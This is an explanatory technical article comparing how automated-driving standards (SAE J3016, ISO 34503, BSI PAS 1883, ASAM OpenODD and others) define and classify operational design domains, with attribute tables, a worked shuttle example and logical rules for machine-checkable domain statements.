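# Operational design domain taxonomies in automated-driving standards

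## What is an operational design domain, and which standards describe it?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which engineers have designed a driving system. These conditions include the type of road, the weather, the light, the other road users and the vehicle's speed. Developers need to write the ODD down because a claim that an automated vehicle is safe means little without saying where and when it applies. Regulators, insurers and road authorities can then work from the same description.

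A motorway chauffeur is a system that drives a car along a motorway in place of the driver. ASAM, an association of car makers, suppliers and research institutes that writes data standards for vehicle development, gives the example of a motorway chauffeur whose operational design domain might be a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions only. Rain puts the car outside that domain, as does a country road or roadworks that send both directions of traffic down one carriageway. The car might still cope with a wet road, but its makers did not design it for one, and the domain statement gives no grounds to expect that it will.

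### The driving task and the levels

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) co-publishes the same text under the same title, with minor editorial differences, as ISO/SAE 22736 (2021).

Both texts separate strategic decisions about a trip (where to go, when to leave) from the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does in real time in traffic. This task consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform this entire task for sustained periods. Automatic emergency braking is not an ADS because it acts only for a moment.

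SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a person is still driving, with varying amounts of help. An ADS belongs to Level 3, 4 or 5, and much of the difference between these levels is in what happens when the system cannot keep driving. If it starts to rain while the motorway chauffeur is driving, a Level 3 ADS prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over, and it can keep driving for at least several seconds while that person gets ready. At Level 4, the person may be asleep. If nobody takes over, the ADS has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition by itself. This is a stable, stopped state, such as being parked on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on. A Level 5 system is designed to drive in rain too, so it does not have this limit.

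A feature's level is separate from its operational design domain, though SAE International acknowledges that its scale combines them for simplicity. An accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 needs both, and J3016 calls this pairing a "usage specification". The level alone can mislead. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on tracks with barriers that keep everyone else out, but a Level 3 car that drives in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

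ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard on ODDs that engineers cite as ISO 34503, describes the domain of a Level 5 system as "unlimited". Under SAE International's narrower definition, a Level 5 system can drive wherever, within its region of the world, a typically skilled person could reasonably drive a conventional vehicle. A white-out snowstorm or a flooded road may still stop it. A car that stays inside the United States for purely legal or business reasons can also count as Level 5.

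The ODD is used mainly in the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The ODD defines that environment. Under guidance from the University of York, the developer must show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state by handing over to a driver or stopping. A developer who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the conditions may need to restrict them further, which is an acceptable way to repair the safety case but makes the car less useful. For example, a chauffeur feature whose cameras perform poorly at dusk could be limited to daytime use.

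### The definition, piece by piece

SAE International defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include, but are not limited to, restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". The first version of J3016 used the term "driving mode" instead, but SAE International later dropped it as imprecise and too narrow.

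The domain is "designed" in the sense that the manufacturer chooses it rather than finding it by measurement. According to a footnote in J3016, that choice may reflect revenue potential and risk management as well as technical limits. The breadth of a domain is therefore only weak evidence of how capable the system is.

The ISO and SAE documents differ slightly on whether the ODD involves safety. The introduction to ISO's standard ties the ODD to what an ADS can do "safely" on a trip. SAE's definition doesn't include "safely", and SAE International states that J3016 implies no judgement about performance. The difference matters because a claim that a vehicle can operate safely has to be tested, while a statement of what it was designed for only describes the developer's intentions. ISO's scope clause uses "designed to function", so its standard contains both readings, and anyone relying on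 a domain statement should find out which one its writer meant.

Each feature has exactly one ODD, so a car with a motorway chauffeur and a valet-parking function has a separate ODD for each. ASAM gives the example of a highway feature that engineers wrongly describe as having "multiple ODDs" for day and night, when its single ODD includes both. Having a single ODD also means that the feature works as designed only when all the ODD's conditions hold together. If the ODD requires a dry road and a central barrier, for example, a dry road alone is not enough.

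The phrase "requisite presence or absence" means that a domain can require certain conditions as well as exclude them. One of SAE International's examples is a Level 3 highway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the car continues by using a digital map, other sensor data or the vehicle in front until the lines return. When they later disappear for longer, the ADS asks the person to take over. SAE International does not necessarily treat a brief change like the first as an exit from the domain, and leaves it to the ADS to determine when the change calls for a fallback. The example does not specify how long a change can last and still count as brief.

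J3016 defines an ODD with an open list of conditions ("including, but not limited to") and gives examples, but it supplies no attribute tree, an ordered breakdown of the driving environment into named kinds of condition. Its five examples range from cruise control on freeways to a driverless vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away by one prescribed route. Two of the five depend on "fair weather", but J3016 gives no limits for rain or wind. SAE International explains that possible domains vary so widely that the document covers them in less detail than the roles of system and user. It does list road types, weather, lighting, lane markings, roadside barriers and median strips as variables a domain might include. An engineer can learn from J3016 what an ODD is, but two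 companies that each wrote one on this basis would have trouble comparing the results.

### The domain and the world

An ODD is a specification of a system, and ASAM identifies confusing it with the road as a common misuse of the term. ISO has separate terms for real-world conditions. The target operational domain (TOD) is the set of conditions in the place where a system is to work, whether or not the system was designed for them. The current operational domain (COD) is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment.

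The motorway chauffeur's design documents define its ODD as divided motorways in dry conditions. The TOD might be a particular motorway between two cities, including its wet winters and roadworks. The COD is the set of conditions around the car at a given moment. When rain starts, the COD changes and no longer fits the ODD, which stays the same.

ISO gives opposite accounts of whether the ODD or the TOD is larger, within a few paragraphs of the same clause. It first says that the TOD will "often" be a superset of the ODD, then that, "in general", one can expect the ODD of any ADS operating within a TOD to be a superset of that TOD. The clause ends by allowing either. The passage is confusing, but each statement holds for one way of using the term.

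If the TOD is a real place, it will usually contain things that no designer wrote down. ISO accepts that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything in a TOD. On this reading, the TOD is larger than the ODD, and the developer has to handle the difference by adding an objective boundary and fallback manoeuvres for when the vehicle crosses it.

If the TOD is a written requirement, the relation is reversed. Suppose a city wants driverless shuttles and lists the conditions on the route, including rain up to a stated rate, two roundabouts and cyclists. Any suitable system must have an ODD that covers everything on the list, and it may cover more. ISO presents this as "another perspective", in which the TOD is a requirement that every ADS in the area must meet. However, ISO uses the terms inconsistently. A few clauses later, it describes a city council writing such a procurement document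 and calls the result an ODD definition, although under its earlier distinction it would be a TOD.

It is also possible that neither set contains the other, a case that ISO does not discuss and that is probably common. For example, a chauffeur designed for dry roads by day and by night might be used in a service that runs only by day, on a route where it often rains. Its ODD would include darkness, which never occurs during the service, but not the rain on the route. For a safety case, it is therefore useful to identify exactly which conditions lie in the TOD but outside the ODD. The relative size of the two sets hardly matters. Even if the two sets match well on paper, the chauffeur still needs a fallback, because the list of conditions on the route will have gaps.

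### Domains and scenarios

Test engineers work mostly with scenarios, which differ from an ODD in that they specify behaviour over time. In ASAM's illustration, the ODD consists of a single-lane road with a T-junction, and passenger cars. A scenario also specifies what the cars do, for example that one of them pulls out of the side road just as the automated vehicle arrives. Similarly, the motorway chauffeur's ODD may include lorries, and a scenario within it could specify that a lorry changes lane thirty metres ahead at 80 km/h. A single ODD allows for any number of scenarios.

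ISO describes how engineers derive test scenarios from an ODD. They first analyse the ODD to create a set of test scenarios. They then choose behaviours from a library, which may include undesired behaviours that test the system's response. They combine the two into a scenario described in words, then refine it step by step until it is concrete enough to run.

ISO wants test scenarios at and beyond the domain's boundary as well as inside it, to check that the ADS switches on and off where it should and that nobody can misuse it in situations it was not built for. Testing the chauffeur on a wet road is therefore legitimate, but the result is evidence about how the system handles leaving its domain and should not count as evidence about driving within it.

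### How the standards fit together

J3016 came first, in January 2014, and did not specify which attributes to use. In April 2020 the AVSC, an industry consortium affiliated with SAE, published a best practice with a conceptual framework and a list of variables that developers could use to describe their domains. The best practice was intended for fleets of Level 4 vehicles and was an industry recommendation rather than a standard.

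The British Standards Institution published the first standard taxonomy, *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, on 31 August 2020. It is usually cited as PAS 1883:2020. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a fast-track standard.

ISO then drafted an international standard, which it put to a vote in July 2022 under the title "Taxonomy for operational design domain". It published the standard as ISO 34503 in August 2023, with "Specification" replacing "Taxonomy" in the title. The new word fits the contents, which include both a taxonomy and a definition format. The taxonomy sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, and the format sets rules for writing an ODD with those attributes. ISO aims the standard mainly at Levels 3 and 4, and it leaves out test procedures for the attributes and requirements for monitoring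 them on the road.

ISO 34503 made much of the British document, PAS 1883:2020, redundant, and BSI withdrew it on 25 March 2025. BSI (2025) describes the replacement, PAS 1883:2025, as guidance for applying ISO 34503, with more on the grammar of domain statements, additional examples, and the superseded content removed. A reference to "PAS 1883" without a year is therefore ambiguous. In older papers it means the 2020 taxonomy, but in newer ones it may mean the guide to the ISO 34503 taxonomy.

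ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD on 3 April 2025, nine days after the withdrawal. OpenODD is a data model and set of exchange formats that let software read a domain statement. It can represent TODs and CODs as well as ODDs. According to its concept document, it was meant to give simulation tools something they could process, which neither the attributes in PAS 1883 nor the high-level format in ISO 34503 did.

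A developer in late 2026 would thus take the definition and the levels from J3016, the attributes and the rules of composition from ISO 34503, advice from PAS 1883:2025, and the file format from OpenODD. The definition and the levels may change, because ISO and SAE began a project to revise their joint text in August 2023. For now, the April 2021 edition of J3016, the latest that SAE International lists, remains in force. ISO 34503 refers to the joint text for its terms without giving a date, which under ISO's rules means the latest edition, so a new definition of the ODD would presumably carry over into the taxonomy.

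SAE has also worked on its own attribute taxonomy, J3259. Straub's *SAE J3259* presented it as a "new work item" with a draft framework, apparently in 2022. SAE does not appear to have published the taxonomy since.

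## How do the taxonomies divide the driving environment?

An attribute tree splits a few broad kinds of condition into narrower ones until each is definite enough for an engineer to allow or exclude, such as a mini-roundabout or a given rate of rainfall. PAS 1883:2020 is the best tree to begin with because its full text is public and ISO 34503 builds on it. It has been withdrawn but remains in use. FAME's *Weather* (2025), an entry that a European project added to an EU-funded glossary of automated mobility, dates from nearly three months after the withdrawal and still cites the 2020 edition.

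BSI divides operating conditions into three branches. Scenery consists of things that stay in place, such as roads and traffic lights. Environmental conditions are the weather and the state of the atmosphere. Dynamic elements are things that can move, including the automated vehicle itself. The taxonomy is a minimum that users may extend. BSI says all attributes are equally important, although it also describes environmental conditions as one of the biggest obstacles to deployment.

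### Scenery

Scenery has six branches: zones, drivable area, junctions, special structures, fixed road structures and temporary road structures.

Zones are areas with their own driving rules or conditions. BSI lists geofenced areas (areas with a boundary on a digital map), traffic management zones, school zones, regions or states, and interference zones, where dense foliage or tall buildings disrupt the positioning signal.

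The drivable area is the largest branch and has six parts. The term is broader than "road" because some low-speed shuttles run on footpaths and in other places without a carriageway.

| Part of the drivable area | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Type | Motorways (with or without active traffic management), radial roads (A-roads), distributor roads (B-roads), minor roads, slip roads, parking, shared space |
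| Geometry | Straight or curved; divided or undivided, with any pavements and edge barriers; uphill, downhill or level |
| Lane specification | Lane dimensions, markings, lane type, number of lanes, left-hand or right-hand traffic |
| Signs | Information, regulatory or warning signs; variable or uniform; full-time or temporary |
| Edge | Line markers, paved or gravel shoulder, grass shoulder, solid barriers, temporary line markers, or none |
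| Surface | Material, damage, and conditions such as ice or standing water |

The clause on drivable area types gives their number as five but lists seven. Software reading the tree would have to resolve this error. The surface has the most detail. Its material can be loose (gravel), segmented (cobblestones) or uniform (asphalt), and its damage can be cracks, potholes, ruts or swells. There are also seven surface conditions: ice, flooding, mirage, snow, standing water, wetness, and contamination by things like leaves, oil or mud.

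Few of these attributes come with a number. BSI requires a radius for curves, but it divides slopes only into up, down and level, with no unit for steepness. A domain that allows "up-slope" therefore covers both a gentle ramp and a very steep hill, unless its writer adds a limit. BSI also distinguishes flooding, which occurs when more water arrives than the drains can carry away, from standing water, which tends to collect in a dip. These categories differ by cause, but BSI gives no depth for either, and depth is what matters to a vehicle.

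Junctions are either roundabouts or intersections. A roundabout is normal, compact, double, large or mini, with or without traffic signals. An intersection is a T-junction, a Y-junction, a staggered junction, a crossroads, or a grade-separated junction, where the roads cross at different heights.

The remaining branches cover structures. Special structures are bridges, tunnels, pedestrian crossings, rail crossings, toll plazas and automatic access control. Fixed road structures are buildings, street lights, street furniture and vegetation. Temporary road structures include road works, detours, temporary signs and refuse collection. BSI does not specify how long something can stay in place and still count as temporary.

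ISO kept this layout in 2023 but changed some of the names. It renamed "fixed road structures" to "basic road structures" and the temporary structures to "temporary drivable area structures", a term that also fits sites with no roads.

### Environmental conditions

This branch contains most of the tree's measurements. Its four parts are weather, particulates, illumination and connectivity. The table gives the main limits in PAS 1883:2020.

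| Condition | Measure | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | m/s, as an average and a gust value | Beaufort scale, for example strong breeze at 10.8–13.8 m/s |
| Rainfall | mm/h, with the period and area of measurement | Light: below 2.5; moderate: 2.5–7.6; heavy: 7.6–50; violent: 50–100; cloudburst: above 100 |
| Snowfall | Visibility as a person judges it | Light: above 1 km; moderate: 0.5–1 km; heavy: below 0.5 km |
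| Mist and fog | Meteorological optical range, in metres | None |
| Ambient light | Lux | Day: above 2000; low ambient light: between day and night; night: below 1 |
| Cloud | Oktas (eighths of the sky) | Clear: 0–1; partly cloudy: 1–7; overcast: 8 |

BSI makes the unit for rainfall compulsory but lets users choose different classes for rainfall, wind and cloud. Its cloud classes overlap, so a sky with one okta of cloud is both clear and partly cloudy.

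A rainfall rate means little without its averaging period. If 1 mm of rain falls in one minute and then the shower stops, the rate is 60 mm/h (violent rain) averaged over that minute, but 1 mm/h (light rain) averaged over an hour. BSI therefore requires the domain statement to include the time interval and spatial scale of the measurement, such as a rain gauge averaged over a minute or a pixel of a rainfall radar image. Rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, so the rate at the vehicle may be well above either figure. A rate in mm/h also leaves out drop size, which affects how much the rain disturbs the sensors.

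BSI recommends averaging wind speed over 2 to 10 minutes. The gust value is the peak of a rolling three-second average. Beaufort speeds strictly refer to measurements 10 m above open, flat ground, so a weather station's reading may differ a lot from the wind that hits a shuttle coming out from behind a building.

Snowfall is the weakest measurement in the taxonomy, although its classes are compulsory. An observer has to judge how far it is possible to see when snow alone is reducing visibility, so a vehicle with no person on board has no direct way to apply the classes. BSI calls them "qualitative guidance" and acknowledges that snowfall rates are hard to measure directly, and that snow building up on surfaces may cause more harm than snow in the air.

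Particulates are marine particles (near coasts), mist and fog, sand and dust, smoke and pollution, and volcanic ash. Their effect on sensors is usually expressed as visibility, but BSI notes that this applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. For mist and fog, it suggests the meteorological optical range, which is the distance over which the air reduces a beam from a standard lamp to 5% of its original strength. A lidar measures distance with laser pulses that must travel to an object and back. If a pulse behaved like lamp light, about 5% of it would survive the round trip to an object 50 m away in uniform fog with an optical range of 100 m. Many lidars use infrared, so this is only a rough guide to what they can detect.

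BSI's numerical limits for light can put an overcast day in the same class as twilight. AVSC lists 1,075 lux as a common light level for an overcast day, which is too dark to count as day under the BSI limits. It falls into "low ambient light", as does twilight at about 11 lux. A full moon gives about 0.1 lux, which counts as night. BSI puts street lights and headlights under "artificial illumination" but does not explain whether their light counts towards the ambient figure. A lit city street at midnight could therefore be "night" or "low ambient light", depending on whether the artificial light is included.

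Daylight has two further attributes: the sun's height above the horizon, in degrees, and its position in front of, behind or to one side of the vehicle. The position depends on the vehicle's heading as well as the environment. It is in the tree because low sun straight ahead can dazzle a camera.

Connectivity includes communication with other vehicles and with infrastructure, and positioning by Galileo, GLONASS or GPS. BSI requires these attributes only if the ADS needs a connection to drive safely. It calls data quality and latency (the delay before data arrives) essential for such systems, but sets no limit for either. Signal strength and interference are optional.

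The British taxonomy mentions air temperature in a note rather than giving it its own branch. The note lists it with hail, freezing rain, humidity and solar flares as something that users may take into account. ISO gave it a clause, which in the 2022 draft was called "outside air temperature" and came before weather, separate from it. In the published standard, ISO moved it into the weather branch and renamed it "ambient air temperature".

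### Dynamic elements

The last branch is short. It consists of traffic and the "subject vehicle", which is the automated vehicle whose domain the engineer is describing.

BSI describes traffic by the density of agents, the volume of traffic, the flow rate, the type of agent, and the presence of special vehicles such as ambulances. Agents include animals and vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Parked vehicles also count as traffic. Density, volume and flow rate are quantities, but BSI gives no units for them, so two developers could both allow "medium" traffic density and mean quite different amounts of traffic. By contrast, BSI specifies the speed of a gentle breeze, although traffic seems at least as relevant to how hard a road is to drive on.

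Speed is the one compulsory attribute of the subject vehicle. Although the ADS chooses how fast to drive, many of the other limits depend on speed. Doubling a car's speed makes its braking distance about four times as long, so visibility that is ample at 30 km/h may be far too short at 60 km/h. Users may also add predefined routes and the manoeuvres the vehicle can perform, such as changing lanes or turning right. BSI suggests that listing manoeuvres is useful for describing a reduced mode after a fault or in bad weather.

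### What counts as scenery

BSI defines scenery as "non-movable elements", which leaves it unclear whether traffic lights and drawbridges count. In its 2022 draft, ISO classified anything with a fixed location as scenery, even if its state changes. Under this rule, a bridge that opens for ships is scenery, and so is a road whose direction of traffic changes with the time of day. In a shorter note to the published definition, ISO states that "non-movable" is not the same as "static" and gives traffic lights and movable bridges as examples.

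This rule works well for a domain statement. An engineer needs to record whether the ADS can handle signal-controlled junctions, but no ADS is designed for green lights only, so whether the light is red at a given moment belongs in a scenario.

By the same logic, a parked car is a dynamic element because it could drive off. The rule is less helpful for conditions with no clear location. BSI classifies rain and falling snow as environmental conditions, but a wet road and snow on the ground as scenery. It also classifies an interference zone as scenery, but the signal it disrupts as an environmental condition.

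The motorway chauffeur's makers designed it for dry conditions only. If its domain statement excludes rainfall but places no limit on the road surface, the car is still inside its domain on a motorway that is soaked ten minutes after the rain has stopped. A statement that means "dry" must therefore cover both rainfall and road surface, which belong to separate branches. Even specialists mix these up. BSI places a note on how road and weather conditions can affect a vehicle's handling and perception under road surface, while FAME uses nearly the same words to explain "weather".

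Connectivity is harder to justify as an environmental condition, because BSI defines the branch as weather and other atmospheric conditions. ISO dealt with this by widening the definition to include connectivity and "other conditions of the environment which are not defined as scenery elements", which makes the branch a catch-all. Taken literally, the new wording would include lorries, since it excludes only scenery, but the separate definition of dynamic elements indicates that this is not intended.

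ISO also added a definition of a traffic agent as "anyone who uses a road", where "road" includes the pavement and other adjacent spaces. On its own, this definition seems to exclude deer, which the British taxonomy counts as traffic.

### A worked example: the Capri shuttle

An annex to PAS 1883:2020 applies the tree to a real trial, in which the Capri project tested an automated shuttle away from public roads in Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. BSI presents the trial's operational design domain first as a checklist and then as text.

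| Attribute | Checklist | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Drivable area type | Shared space; no to the six other types | Shared space |
| Geometry | Straight, curved, uphill, downhill, level | The same |
| Lanes, signs and edges | Not applicable | No entry |
| Surface material | Segmented and uniform; no to loose | Segmented and uniform |
| Surface damage | Cracks and swells; no to potholes and ruts | Cracks and swells |
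| Snow and standing water on the surface | Small depths only | Allowed, with no limit on depth |
| Ice and flooding | No | No entry |
| Wind | No entry | Up to 15 m/s |
| Rainfall | No entry | Up to 10 mm/h |
| Snowfall | No entry | Light and moderate |
| Illumination | No entry | Day, night, cloudiness, artificial light |
| Other road users | No entry | Vulnerable road users, animals, non-motorised agents |

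The park in the example has no lanes or road signs in the usual sense, so the checklist marks three parts of the drivable area as not applicable. The example also shows why numbers are better than class names. The shuttle's rainfall limit of 10 mm/h lies inside the "heavy" class, which runs from 7.6 to 50 mm/h. Allowing "heavy rain" would have permitted up to five times the shuttle's stated limit, while allowing only "up to moderate rain" would have excluded some conditions the shuttle could handle.

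The two versions describe different domains. The checklist limits snow and standing water to "small depths", without giving a figure, and the text sets no limit. Only the text covers weather and road users. The checklist explicitly rules out potholes and ice, but the text just leaves them off its list of what is allowed, so their status depends on whether the reader assumes that anything unlisted is excluded.

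The example also falls short of BSI's own requirements. Neither version gives the shuttle's speed, which every domain is supposed to include. The rainfall limit has no time interval or spatial scale. The wind limit could refer to average speed or gusts, so it is unclear whether the shuttle could run on a day with an average wind of 12 m/s and gusts of 17 m/s. Fog has no entry. These omissions are easy to make, and since they appear in the standard's own case study, they are presumably common elsewhere.

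A second example in the same annex, for an imaginary road vehicle, allows curves "up to 1/500 m (radius of curvature)". As written, this is a radius of up to two millimetres, and a program would treat it as one. An engineer would guess that it was probably meant to be a curvature of up to 1/500 per metre, which is a radius of at least 500 m.

### Other ways to divide the road

Several other groups divided up the driving environment at about the same time, and each group's top-level categories reflect their intended use.

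In 2018, Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka wrote a test-case framework for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It has six categories: physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones. The British taxonomy includes most of this material, but at a different level of its hierarchy. For example, it lists zones under scenery and connectivity under the environment.

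In the same year, Krzysztof Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo published an ontology, a formal model of the things in a domain and the relations between them. He divided the driving environment into road structure, road users, animals, other obstacles and environmental conditions. He gave animals their own category, whereas BSI counts them as a type of traffic agent.

AVSC drew on NHTSA's categories for its lexicon, which has seven groups: weather-related conditions, road surface conditions, roadway infrastructure, operational constraints, road users, non-static roadside objects and connectivity. Non-static roadside objects are things like dustbins, which are neither fixed nor really dynamic, but appear regularly and are awkward to map.

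The larger difference is where a developer should start. BSI begins with classes of road. AVSC calls this a top-down approach and advises against it, because authorities apply road classes subjectively and inconsistently and the classes leave out many details of individual roads. It recommends mapping the actual routes first and then recording what is on them. Its example domain is downtown Detroit within a mapped boundary, in daylight, at up to 35 mph, with at most light rain or snow. Starting with routes suits a taxi fleet in one city, but it would suit the motorway chauffeur less well, since its makers want to sell it to people who live near many different motorways.

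Scenario builders had different needs again. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, extended a model that the German research project PEGASUS had used for motorways. It grew from an earlier version with four layers. The current six are:

1. the road network and traffic guidance objects, such as signs and markings
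2. roadside structures
3. temporary modifications of the first two layers
4. dynamic objects
5. environmental conditions
6. digital information

The model sorts things mainly by whether they change during a scenario, which typically covers a short period. Layers 1 to 3 contain only things that stay the same, and anything that changes belongs in Layer 4 or above. A standing tree is in Layer 2, a falling tree is in Layer 4, and a tree lying across the road is in Layer 3. This split lets engineers reuse the same map for many recordings of a junction. It also matches two existing file formats, one for roads and one for what happens on them.

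Scholtes and colleagues also allow an object and its properties to be in different layers. A traffic light is in Layer 1, but its current colour is in Layer 6. Street lamps are in Layer 2, and their light is in Layer 5. This is more precise than BSI's tree, and scenarios need that precision because they have to specify when the light turns red. The model also leaves out anything that depends on one road user's point of view, such as whether a van blocks the view of a child, so it would exclude BSI's attribute for the sun's position relative to the vehicle.

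"Temporary" was hard to define here too. An earlier version of the model had used a limit of one day. Scholtes and colleagues looked for a better limit in German regulations and found 180 days for road markings and three months for buildings. They concluded that users should decide case by case what counts as temporary.

The following table shows where four familiar things belong under each scheme.

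| | BSI | Six-layer model | NHTSA | AVSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | Scenery | Layer 1, with its state in Layer 6 | Objects | Roadway infrastructure |
| Wet road | Scenery | Layer 5, environmental conditions | Environmental conditions | Road surface conditions |
| Road works | Scenery | Layer 3, with vehicles in Layer 4 | Zones | Operational constraints |
| Mobile network coverage | Environmental conditions | Layer 6, digital information | Connectivity | Connectivity |

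None of these placements is wrong, and a person looking up whether a system can drive on a wet road will find the answer in any of them. The differences cause trouble when someone writes a rule for a whole branch. For example, "all scenery allowed" includes icy roads under BSI's scheme, but the six-layer model does not put ice in its road layers.

### Heavy rain, defined three ways

Taxonomies that share an attribute can still set different limits for it. BSI's PAS 1883:2020 and AVSC's lexicon both include rainfall, and both set the boundary between light and moderate rain at about 2.5 mm/h and the start of heavy rain at about 7.6 mm/h. But PAS 1883:2020 has a separate class for violent rain, which begins at 50 mm/h, while the lexicon has no class above heavy rain and so no upper limit for it. A system whose domain includes "heavy rain" would therefore have to handle rain falling at 80 mm/h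 under AVSC's definition but not under BSI's.

The concept document for ASAM's *OpenODD* repeats the AVSC classes in its sample list of parameters. It also includes a third definition of heavy rain, more than 5 mm/h with drops larger than 1 mm, but only in an example illustrating the syntax of the proposed language.

The cloud cover classes also conflict. AVSC classifies a sky at seven oktas as "cloudy", while BSI classifies it as "partly cloudy". But their snowfall classes are practically identical.

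BSI and AVSC also disagree about what such a label is for. BSI expects the ADS to monitor the attributes in the domain, or a safety operator or dispatcher to do so during trials. AVSC uses "moderate rain" as a stand-in for how much the weather obscures the sensors. The term gives the public a rough idea of when the service will run and does not imply that the vehicle measures rainfall. AVSC's approach reflects more accurately how perception systems work, but it makes the domain statement harder to check afterwards, because a roadside rain gauge could not show whether the vehicle had left its domain. AVSC acknowledges this and warns that its terms may not be suitable for judging after the event how an ADS should have behaved.

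### What a branch of the tree means

ASAM's more basic criticism is that the existing taxonomies are hierarchies whose parent-child links often mean different things in different parts of the tree, and nobody has formally specified these links. ASAM considers this one reason software cannot use the taxonomies as they are.

In the British taxonomy, the link between a category and its parent can mean different things. A mini-roundabout is a kind of roundabout, the number of lanes is part of a lane specification, flow rate is a measurement of traffic, and cloudiness affects illumination. A person reads each link correctly without noticing the change, but a program that assumes every child is a kind of its parent will classify flow rate as a kind of traffic.

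The same program would also have difficulty with junctions. BSI lists roundabouts and intersections as separate categories at the same level of its tree, but a note underneath describes roundabouts as "a special type of intersection". A choice made at one level normally applies to everything below it, so if a domain excludes intersections, the tree suggests that roundabouts are unaffected, while the note suggests that they are excluded too.

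ASAM proposes building two trees instead of one, with every link meaning "is a type of". The first tree contains attributes, such as rain, which are either part of a domain or not. The second contains parameters, such as rainfall rate and droplet size, which have numerical values and units. Each parameter describes one or more attributes. Categories under the same parent, such as cars and trucks under "vehicle", ideally don't overlap.

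The separation is useful because it distinguishes whether a system can drive in rain from how much rain it can handle. But the rule is hard to follow consistently. In ASAM's own sample tree, "obstruction" is a subclass of connectivity, although an obstruction, such as a tunnel that blocks the satellite signal, is not a type of connectivity.

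## How is a domain written down so that a machine can check it?

To check a vehicle's situation against a domain, a program needs a yes or no for every combination of conditions the vehicle could meet. ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD therefore treats a domain statement as a function. The function takes a value for each attribute, for example a motorway, no rain and 60 km/h, and returns true if that combination is inside the domain and false otherwise. ASAM compares the domain statement to the search condition in a database query that returns every situation in the domain.

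*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) describes the same idea with sets. Each attribute i has a set of possible values Dᵢ, and the operational domain is the set of all combinations, D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ. If the only attributes are the type of road (motorway, regional or rural) and whether pedestrians are present, there are 3 × 2 = 6 combinations. A system's ODD is a subset of the operational domain, and the ODD specification is a finite list of statements that defines this subset.

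Engineers often use "ODD" for both the subset and the specification. Shakeri separates them because the subset can be infinite. For example, nobody can list every speed below 60 km/h, but one short statement covers them all. Two specifications can look different and still describe the same domain, so comparing their text is not enough to tell whether the domains match.

Shakeri also argues that the "ODD taxonomies" of ISO and BSI are misnamed, because they describe the operational domain, where any vehicle might drive, and an ODD is one system's selection from that domain.

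Turning a sentence into a formula can change its meaning. Shakeri's example system may drive at speeds "up to" 60 km/h, but his formula requires a speed below 60 km/h. The difference hardly matters in a textbook example, but a program following the formula will exclude a car travelling at exactly 60 km/h, which the sentence allows.

### Why a checklist is not enough

A checklist gives each attribute its own yes or no. Suppose the makers of the motorway chauffeur extend it to country roads, where it drives more slowly and can handle rain, but still limit it to dry weather on motorways. The domain then includes three of the four combinations of road type and weather, excluding only motorways in rain.

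| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Inside | Outside |
| Country road | Inside | Inside |

Suppose a system may drive on country roads in dry weather or rain, but on motorways only in dry weather. A checklist needs ticks for both road types and both kinds of weather, because each appears in at least one permitted combination. But these four ticks also permit motorways in the rain, and removing the tick for rain wrongly excludes country roads in the rain. No set of ticks gives exactly the three right combinations, because a checklist permits every ticked road type in every ticked kind of weather.

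The conditional rule "if the road is a motorway, there is no rain" can express the domain. In logic, an "if–then" statement is false only when the first part is true and the second part is false, so this rule excludes only the combination of motorway and rain. ASAM's concept paper gives the same example, written as "SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain" in one of its two trial syntaxes.

Shakeri leaves conditional statements to future work, although his grammar can already express simple ones. It contains "and" and "not", and "if A, then B" means the same as "not (A and not B)". The grammar lacks a convenient notation for conditions and a way to describe how long they last.

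ISO requires developers to define such dependencies between attributes in a prescribed format. Its example is an ADS that may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry and 40 km/h when it is raining. Adding these speeds to the chauffeur's roads gives a small but complete domain:

1. The road is a motorway or a country road.
2. If the road is a motorway, rainfall is 0 mm/h.
3. If rainfall is above 0 mm/h, speed is at most 40 km/h.
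4. Speed is at most 70 km/h.

In symbols, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and → means "if–then":

(road = motorway ∨ road = country) ∧ (road = motorway → rain = 0) ∧ (rain > 0 → speed ≤ 40) ∧ (speed ≤ 70)

The next table checks two situations by hand. In both, the car is travelling at 35 km/h in rain of 2 mm/h.

| Rule | Country road | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Permitted road | True | True |
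| 2. No rain on motorways | True, because the road is not a motorway | False |
| 3. At most 40 km/h in rain | True | True |
| 4. At most 70 km/h | True | True |
| Result | Inside | Outside |

All four rules must be true, so one failure puts the second car outside its domain. Slowing down would not help, because rule 2 does not depend on speed. A car travelling at 50 km/h on a wet country road would break only rule 3 and could return to its domain by braking.

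### Objective boundaries

ISO 34503's definition format covers inclusion, exclusion and conditional statements, relationships between attributes, objective boundaries, and ways to combine statements. ASAM describes it as structured natural language for human users. The standard requires the writer to give an objective measurement for every attribute, such as a rainfall rate in mm/h instead of just "light rain".

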